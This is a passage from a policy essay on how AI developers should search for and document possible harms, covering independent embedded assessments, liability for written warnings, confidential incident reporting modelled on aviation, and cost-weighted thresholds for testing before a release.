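This kind of checking is spreading. METR had already run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes as assessing the risks from misaligned agents inside the companies. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them when the findings become inconvenient. Outsiders also cannot replace the company's own search, because only its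 staff know all the places where evidence might be. It would be better for the company to look for harms and for someone it cannot dismiss to judge whether it looked hard enough.

### Warnings as evidence in court

The chatbot lawsuits have already given company lawyers a reason to discourage written warnings. If a developer lists 200 possible harms and one occurs, a jury will see that entry and its date, and hear less about the other 199.

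Companies are understandably cautious about looking for harms, but not looking gives them little protection, since they can be liable for harm they should have foreseen even if no one at the company wrote it down. The records that hurt the tobacco companies and Meta most showed staff finding evidence of harm while the company reassured the public.

Law can also make honesty less risky. American federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use safety improvements made after an injury to prove that the product was defective, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make improvements. The rule does not cover warnings written before the injury. Aviation has gone further by protecting people who report problems. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation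 can usually avoid a penalty. A similar programme for AI would encourage staff to report small failures, but it should not protect companies that hide known dangers, as Brown & Williamson did.

### How far the duty should go

A duty to identify every possible harm would never end, because people can always imagine another. It would hurt small developers most, but any company could spend its whole safety budget on unlikely scenarios or produce a list so long that nobody would read it.

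The usual way to limit a developer's search for harms is to specify the steps it must take rather than the harms it must consider. A regulator can require the developer to consult certain sources, such as complaints, incident reports and outside experts, to spend a set amount of time on open-ended testing, and to record why it set a risk aside. A developer that does this has met its duty even if it misses a harm. But a company can follow every step without much curiosity, so somebody independent should sometimes check the reasons it recorded.

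It also helps to require more evidence for some steps than for others, since a false alarm does far less damage when it adds a harm to a list than when it delays a launch. Suppose that missing a real harm would be 100 times as bad as a needless week of testing, and that needlessly delaying a release would be 25 times as bad. By the formula for weighing missed harms against false alarms, a test that would catch the harm is worth running once the chance that the harm is real exceeds about 1%, and a delay is worthwhile above 20%. The expert testers' unease about GPT-4o may not have justified cancelling the update, but it easily justified another week of testing.
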